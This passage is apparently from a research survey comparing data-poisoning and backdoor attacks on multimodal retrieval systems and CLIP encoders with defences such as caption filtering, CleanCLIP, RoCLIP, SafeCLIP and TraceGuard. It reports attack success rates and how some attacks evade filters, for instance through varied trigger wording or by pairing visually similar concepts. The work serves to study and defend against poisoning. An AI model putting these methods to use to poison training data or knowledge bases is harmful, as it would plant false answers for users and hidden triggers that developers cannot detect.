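These rates are probably higher than an attacker could expect in practice. The questions came from WebQA, a set of questions about web images, but the knowledge bases consisted of everyday photographs from MS-COCO or Flickr30k. Liang and colleagues do not mention adding the genuine pictures. If they left them out, the edited rooster competed with street scenes and kitchens but not with the original rooster. Ha and colleagues' test included the genuine entry. The rates also exclude the 27% of edits that failed the check, although an attacker could retry those.

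In the test with the original image, the false caption had no visible effect until a false picture came with it. This suggests that *MM-POISONRAG* does not work mainly through text, although Liang and colleagues describe it that way. The two studies are more alike than they seem, since in both the attack succeeded when the picture fitted the question and showed the wrong answer.

### Other kinds of query

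The image matters less when the retriever uses both the image and the text of an entry. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) consider users who submit a photograph with a question, such as a picture of the White House and "Which building is shown?". The retriever, a CLIP model adapted to this task, compares the whole query with whole entries. The attacker plants five entries per query in a knowledge base of 481,782 image-text pairs (InfoSeek) or 335,135 pairs (OVEN).

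Their comparison with simpler attacks shows how much each part contributes. The table gives the retrieval success rate for 50 queries on each dataset when the system retrieves three entries.

| What the attacker fits to the query | InfoSeek | OVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 1% | 3% |
| Text only | 5% | 29% |
| Image only | 19% | 63% |
| Both, with a generated image and adjusted pixels | 97% | 95% |
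| Both, with an exact copy of the user's photograph | 100% | 100% |

Neither the image nor the text is enough by itself on InfoSeek, but on OVEN the image alone often is. The easiest attack to carry out is the exact copy, in which the attacker reuses the user's photograph and adds a text that begins with the user's question and then supports the wrong answer. On InfoSeek, this attack led eight models to give the attacker's answer in 98% of cases on average.

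The attacker needs to know the photograph and the question in advance. This is plausible for a product picture that many websites share, but not for a photo the user has just taken. Chang and colleagues' crafted captions have the same limitation.

Some systems store whole document pages as images, so the text is part of the picture. Liang and colleagues discuss an attack by Shereen and colleagues (2026) that plants a single page image in such a system. The main version of the attack adjusts the image's pixels using gradients, which requires access to the models. Another version avoids this requirement by putting written text into the page. The distinction between poisoning text and poisoning images matters less here because an attacker can do both with one picture.

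### Checking new entries

The operator of a knowledge base can check whether each caption matches its image before accepting the entry. This works badly against attackers who falsify both, because a generated picture of a white dress matches a caption about a white dress. Ha and colleagues set such a filter to reject 5% of genuine entries, and it caught none of the planted ones. A second filter, which looked for strange text and altered pixels, caught between 3% and 10% of planted entries. It rejected 5% of genuine entries but a smaller share of the images designed to disrupt every question.

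Liang and colleagues had similar results with edited images. An image-forgery detector stopped 7 of 180. A check on the generated captions, which included a web search for factual errors, stopped 41. The captions seldom mentioned the false detail, so the fact-checker could seldom detect it.

Liu and colleagues report that removing duplicate entries helps against the attack that copies the user's photograph, but not against generated images. Searching by only the image or only the text also reduced the attacks' success, but made the system less useful.

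Giving the model more than one image protects it a little. When Liang and colleagues gave it the top three results instead of only the first, the share of attacks that produced the wrong answer fell from 71% to 63%. The extra images were the next-best matches from a collection of everyday photographs, so they probably contained little that was relevant to the question. A second genuine picture of the same subject might have helped more.

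## Filtering poisoned pairs and repairing poisoned encoders

Querybank normalisation corrects search rankings but leaves the encoders unchanged. A developer can deal with poisoned training pairs by removing them before training, weakening their influence during training, or repairing the encoders afterwards.

### Removing pairs that don't match

An aeroplane photograph with a sheep caption is suspicious because the caption doesn't match the image. Yang and colleagues used such mismatches to defend against their own class attack. They embedded every training pair with a pretrained CLIP model, ViT-B/16, separate from the ViT-B/32 model they planned to fine-tune, and measured the cosine distance between each image and its caption. The distances centred on about 0.75 for clean pairs and about 0.85 for poisoned pairs, so they discarded every pair above 0.80 and fine-tuned on the rest.

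| Training data | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 0.280 | 0.864 | 0.936 | 2.2 |
| Poisoned, then filtered | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 49.6 |

After filtering, an aeroplane reached the top ten for 2 of the 125 sheep captions, down from 117. The count for the original CLIP was 4, so the filter removed practically all of the effect. Ordinary accuracy was barely lower than for a model trained on clean data. Hit@10 for the correct item was 0.978 instead of 0.984 for image queries, and 0.970 instead of 0.971 for text queries.

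The filter needs an encoder that the attacker hasn't poisoned. If the filtering model already associated sheep with aeroplanes, the false pairs would look normal.

The filter also needs a threshold. Yang and colleagues suggest that the developer choose it by labeling a random sample of pairs by hand. But at a poisoning rate of 0.08%, a sample of 1,000 pairs would contain fewer than one poisoned pair on average. The sample would mostly show how clean pairs are distributed, and the developer would have to decide how many of them to lose. Yang and colleagues don't report how many clean pairs their threshold removed. If it removed 5%, the developer would lose about 8,000 clean pairs to remove 125 poisoned ones.

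A model being trained from scratch works badly as a filter for its own training data. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman tried this after one epoch of training on a million pairs from CC3M. They set the filtering threshold using knowledge of which pairs were false, which made the test unrealistically easy. When 0.005% of the pairs were false, removing three quarters of them also removed 15.7% of the clean data. When 0.1% were false, it removed 98.3% of the clean data, perhaps because the model had already learned many of the false pairs.

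Filtering at the lower rate didn't stop the attack either. The attack still succeeded on 58.3% of the chosen images according to the results table (the text gives 53.84%), down from 93.75% without the filter. Each image had 50 false captions, so even a filter that caught 85% of them would leave seven or eight.

### Retraining on clean data

If the model is already poisoned, the developer can fine-tune it again on clean pairs. Yang and colleagues did this with Visual Genome, using batches of 128 pairs. On Flickr-PASCAL, Hit@10 for the attack fell from 0.936 to 0.032 after 50 steps, or about 6,400 pairs. A Hit@10 of 0.032 corresponds to 4 of the 125 sheep captions, the same as for the original CLIP.

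The size of the gradients may explain the speed. A poisoned model makes large errors on correct sheep pairs, so these pairs change its embeddings sharply, just as false pairs change those of a clean model.

On Flickr-PASCAL, the repair lowered ordinary Hit@10 for text queries from 0.971 to 0.954. On MS-COCO, it raised the score to 0.945, compared with 0.836 for an unpoisoned model, so the extra training must also have improved the model in other ways.

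The learning rate affects the repair. Yang and colleagues tried three rates for five epochs each:

| Learning rate | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.136 | 0.384 | 0.472 | 89.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 76.6 |
| 0.00001 | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.048 | 41.7 |

Both lower rates worked. At the highest rate, nearly half of the sheep captions still had an aeroplane in their top ten results, compared with about 40% for a random order. But the highest-ranked aeroplane had an average rank of 89, much further down than the 19 or so expected by chance. The high rate may have damaged the model as well as leaving some of the poison in place. Yang and colleagues don't report ordinary accuracy for each rate, so we can't tell from their results.

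Repairing an encoder this way mainly requires a clean dataset that covers the subjects of the attack. Visual Genome describes both sheep and aeroplanes, so its pairs contradicted the false association between them. Yang and colleagues did not test a dataset without these subjects, and a developer who doesn't know the attacker's target can't check whether a dataset covers it. The developer also can't assume that a copy of Visual Genome is clean, since the same researchers had planted their attack through a poisoned copy.

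### CleanCLIP and image triggers

Ordinary retraining works much less well against a trigger. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) trained models on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned images, so that they would classify any picture with the trigger as a banana. They then fine-tuned the models on 100,000 clean pairs, but none of these contained the trigger, so nothing in them directly contradicted the false association.

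CleanCLIP therefore adds a loss that trains each encoder separately. The program makes an altered copy of every image, for example by changing its colours, and an altered copy of every caption, for example by replacing words with synonyms. It then trains the model to match each item with its own copy:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{SS}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{u_j\cdot\tilde{u}_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{u_j\cdot\tilde{u}_k/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{v_j\cdot\tilde{v}_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{v_j\cdot\tilde{v}_k/\tau}}\right)
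$$

Here $u_j$ and $v_j$ are the embeddings of an image and a caption, as before, and $\tilde{u}_j$ and $\tilde{v}_j$ are those of their copies. The left-hand fraction compares only images with each other, and the right-hand fraction only captions, so neither can reward the model for linking a patch to the word "banana". The full loss adds this expression to the ordinary contrastive loss, which keeps images and captions aligned.

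The table gives the attack's success rate in per cent for four kinds of trigger. BadNet is a visible patch, Blended and WaNet are hard to see, and the label-consistent attack puts a patch on pictures that already have correct banana captions.

| Fine-tuning loss | BadNet | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 83.6 |
| Contrastive loss only | 99.8 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 70.1 |
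| Separate loss only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5 | 9.8 | 0.1 | 11.1 |

Used alone, the separate loss removes the trigger almost completely but also erases some of the model's links between images and captions. Ordinary accuracy against BadNet fell from 19.1% to 13.1% with the separate loss alone, but only to 18.1% with both losses.

The embeddings show the same effect. In the poisoned model, a photograph and its copy with the Blended trigger had an average cosine similarity of 0.19. After CleanCLIP, the average rose to 0.72, close to the 0.80 of a model trained without the trigger.

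Bansal and colleagues also poisoned OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it. CleanCLIP, this time using 250,000 clean pairs, reduced that attack's success rate from 94.6% to 17%. Smaller clean datasets worked less well. In the models trained on CC3M, BadNet still succeeded 53% of the time after fine-tuning on 10,000 clean pairs.

### RoCLIP

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP work during the original training run and don't need a clean dataset. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman designed RoCLIP to exploit the fact that the model initially learns false pairs more slowly than true ones.

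The program keeps a pool of captions equal to about 2% of the dataset and continually replaces the oldest with new ones. In every third epoch, it trains the model to match each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of the image's own. A correctly captioned photograph of a deer will usually be matched with another deer caption. If an attacker has paired the photograph with truck captions, it will probably be matched with a deer caption or a random one, because the model has not yet placed it near trucks. That epoch therefore does not reinforce the false pair.

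In the remaining epochs, the model trains on the original pairs, including the false ones. To make the false pairs harder to memorise, the program crops and recolours the images at random and swaps, deletes or replaces words in the captions.

In the original 2023 tests, RoCLIP reduced successful attacks on chosen images from 15 of 16 to 2 of 16, and it lowered the success rate of a patch backdoor from 78% to 0%. In a smaller experiment with 100,000 pairs, the random changes alone lowered the success rate on chosen images from 75% to 12.5%, and the caption pool alone lowered it to 0%.

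The defense also lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, from 9.6% to 6.6%. In a later test, the same team used the pool every second epoch, and average zero-shot accuracy over ten datasets fell by 9.7 percentage points.

### SafeCLIP

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman published SafeCLIP in 2024 to avoid this loss of accuracy. It delays matching images with captions until it has found pairs that it can trust:

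1. For five epochs, the model compares images only with images and captions only with captions. A cat photograph moves towards other cats, and an aeroplane caption moves towards other aeroplane captions, even if an attacker has paired the two.
2. The model trains once on all the pairs with the ordinary contrastive loss, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This links large groups, such as cat photographs and cat captions, before the false pairs have much effect.
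3. The program computes the cosine similarity of every pair and fits two bell curves to the results. A pair enters the "safe" set if it has a probability above 0.9 of belonging to the curve with the higher average.
4. Training continues with the contrastive loss on the safe set. The model still learns from the other images and captions, but separately. After every epoch, the program measures the similarities again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the data.

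On a million pairs from CC3M, the safe set initially contained 11.4% of the data and had a poisoning rate of 0.000375%, down from the original 0.05%. Lowering the probability threshold to 0.5 expanded the set to almost half of the data but raised its poisoning rate about 17-fold. Raising the threshold to 0.95 halved the safe set, and on Visual Genome it left the set practically empty.

In the original tests, attacks on chosen images succeeded between 62.5% and 93.75% of the time without a defence, depending on the dataset. SafeCLIP reduced this to 0% on all four datasets. RoCLIP also reached 0% on three of them, but 37.5% of attacks still succeeded on Visual Genome. SafeCLIP also kept ordinary accuracy close to that of standard CLIP.

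### ToxicTextCLIP against the three defences

The early results for all three methods now look too optimistic. In 2025, Yao and colleagues tested the methods against ToxicTextCLIP, whose captions describe backgrounds that suit the false class. The table gives their results on CC3M. The first two score columns show how often a chosen image received the false label, and the others show how often a text query containing ToxicTextCLIP's trigger returned a boat.

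| Defence | Existing captions | ToxicTextCLIP captions | Word trigger, Hit@1 | Word trigger, Hit@10 | Sentence trigger, Hit@1 | Sentence trigger, Hit@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.50% | 95.83% | 92.66% | 100% | 98.68% | 100% |
| RoCLIP | 33.33% | 70.83% | 48.21% | 97.74% | 91.15% | 99.62% |
| SafeCLIP | 25.00% | 64.17% | 29.72% | 67.73% | 60.96% | 82.53% |
| CleanCLIP | 45.83% | 75.00% | 90.66% | 99.44% | 86.63% | 100% |

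Each defence lowers the success rate, but none brings it near zero. RoCLIP left 17 of the 24 chosen images with the false label, and CleanCLIP left 18. SafeCLIP's 64.17% isn't a possible share of 24 images, so it may be a misprint. With so few images, chance alone could produce a drop as large as CleanCLIP's about 10% of the time. But all three defences also lowered the success rate on YFCC, from 91.67% to between 54% and 83%.

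ToxicTextCLIP's captions don't explain all of the gap between these results and the original ones. In the original tests, SafeCLIP reduced the success rate of attacks with existing captions to 0%, but here such an attack succeeded on a quarter of the images. Yao and colleagues trained with each defence for 10 epochs, while the original tests used 48 for SafeCLIP and 24 for RoCLIP. The shorter training may have changed how well the defences worked.

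The trigger results measure retrieval directly. With RoCLIP or CleanCLIP, a boat still appears in the top ten results almost every time, so a user would hardly notice the defense. SafeCLIP has a visible effect, especially on the word trigger, but its Hit@10 of 67.73% is still far above the 5.84% without an attack.

Yao and colleagues also tried ONION, a text-only filter that deletes words one at a time and checks whether a language model scores the remaining sentence as much more natural. This can expose a rare word such as "zx", but ONION caught only about 3.2% of the samples with the trigger sentence "Please return high-quality results", which consists of ordinary words that fit together.

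### TraceGuard and plain similarity filtering

Li and colleagues later tested a simple similarity filter, which was not among the three defences above, on ToxicTextCLIP. They compared their own filter, TraceGuard (September 2026), with CLIPScore, which rates a pair by the similarity of its CLIP embeddings.

TraceGuard compares each pair with the rest of the dataset. A public CLIP model embeds all the images and captions, and the program finds the ten nearest neighbours of each. One of its six measurements is

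$$
S(i)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}(i)}v_i\cdot v_j
$$

where $\mathcal{N}(i)$ contains the ten pairs whose images are most like image i. The score is high if similar images have similar captions. Suppose the neighbours of an aeroplane photograph have captions about aeroplanes. A correct caption might have an average similarity of 0.7 to them, while a sheep caption might have only 0.3 (these values are invented).

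A second measurement reverses this by comparing the images of similar captions. Two more measure how much the image neighbours and caption neighbours differ. The last two look for short phrases that recur across the dataset, and for phrases whose deletion makes a caption more like those of similar images.

The program combines the six measurements into five rankings and counts how many of them place a pair in their most suspicious tenth. Each pair thus gets a score from 0 to 5. To decide how much data to remove, the program tries several shares $p$ of the most suspicious pairs and chooses the one with the highest value of

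$$
p\,(c_p-2)
$$

where $c_p$ is the average score inside the selected set minus the average outside it. Suppose the top 2% average 4.5 and the rest 0.42. The value is 0.02 × (4.08 − 2), or about 0.042. If the top 5% average only 3.0 and the rest 0.37, the value is about 0.032, so the program would choose 2%. It then refines the selection, for example by adding other pairs that contain the same rare phrase.

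Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of poisoned examples and 5.4% of clean ones. Eight of the attacks target image-text training:

| Attack | Poison removed by CLIPScore | Poison removed by TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | 97.4% | 100% |
| Chosen image | 100% | 100% |
| MM-Poison (Yang and colleagues' method) | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| BadCLIP | 97.7% | 99.2% |
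| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 91.3% |
| C² Attack | 1.1% | 99.6% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 100% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.1% | 100% |

CLIPScore and TraceGuard both removed roughly 4% to 5% of the clean data in these tests. They performed about equally well on the first five attacks, including the kind that redirects sheep searches to aeroplanes. TraceGuard does better against attacks whose images and captions still match well enough to pass a similarity check.

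However, a high detection rate doesn't necessarily stop an attack. ToxicTextCLIP's success rate was 93.1% before TraceGuard and 94.0% after. In a separate test, Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned pairs that TraceGuard found, and the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. Removing every poisoned pair reduced this to 1.6%.

If each photograph had 35 false captions, as in Yao and colleagues' tests, TraceGuard would leave about three of them, which was sometimes enough for Carlini and Terzis's attack to succeed. CLIPScore would leave about two, so it might not stop ToxicTextCLIP either.

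TraceGuard also has trouble when poison is rare. In a test that varied the poisoning rate of BadCLIP++, TraceGuard missed the poisoned examples at all four rates below 5%. On datasets with no poison, it removed 5% to 10% of the data, or 20% when the data came from several sources.

### How the tests compare

| Defence | Stage | What it needs | Attacks tested | Was retrieval measured? | Did the attacker know the defence? |
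|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity filter | Before training | Trusted encoder and a threshold | Class attack; others for detection only | Yes, text to image | No |
| Clean fine-tuning | After training | Clean pairs that cover the concept | Class attack | Yes, text to image | No |
| RoCLIP | During training | Changes to training | Chosen images, image triggers, ToxicTextCLIP | Only with text triggers | One limited test |
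| SafeCLIP | During training | Changes to training and a threshold | Chosen images, image triggers, ToxicTextCLIP | Only with text triggers | One limited test |
| CleanCLIP | After training | About 100,000 clean pairs | Image triggers, ToxicTextCLIP | Only with text triggers | No |
| ONION | Before training | A language model | ToxicTextCLIP's sentence trigger | No, only detection | No |
| TraceGuard | Before training | Trusted encoder | 19 configurations | Main results give no Hit@K | Yes, with full knowledge |

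An attacker who expects a similarity filter can link concepts that already look alike. Li and colleagues found that CLIPScore removed none of the poisoned examples made by MP-Nav, which selects similar concepts. However, that test involved a model that generates text.

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman tested RoCLIP against an attacker who chose visually similar categories, such as cats and dogs or footballs and basketballs, and report that the defence still worked. To test SafeCLIP, they put a trigger on images with correct captions, to exploit the stage that trains on images alone. After the warm-up, 94.5% of these images fell outside the safe set, and the attack's success rate was 0%.

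Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard against an attacker with complete knowledge of it. For the Text-Guided Backdoor, the attacker alternated between two wordings to make the repeated phrase less obvious. TraceGuard then caught only 12.7% of the poisoned examples, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. For BadCLIP++, changing both the images and the wording reduced detection to 1%, but the attack's success rate without any defence also fell, from 87.4% to 8.1%.
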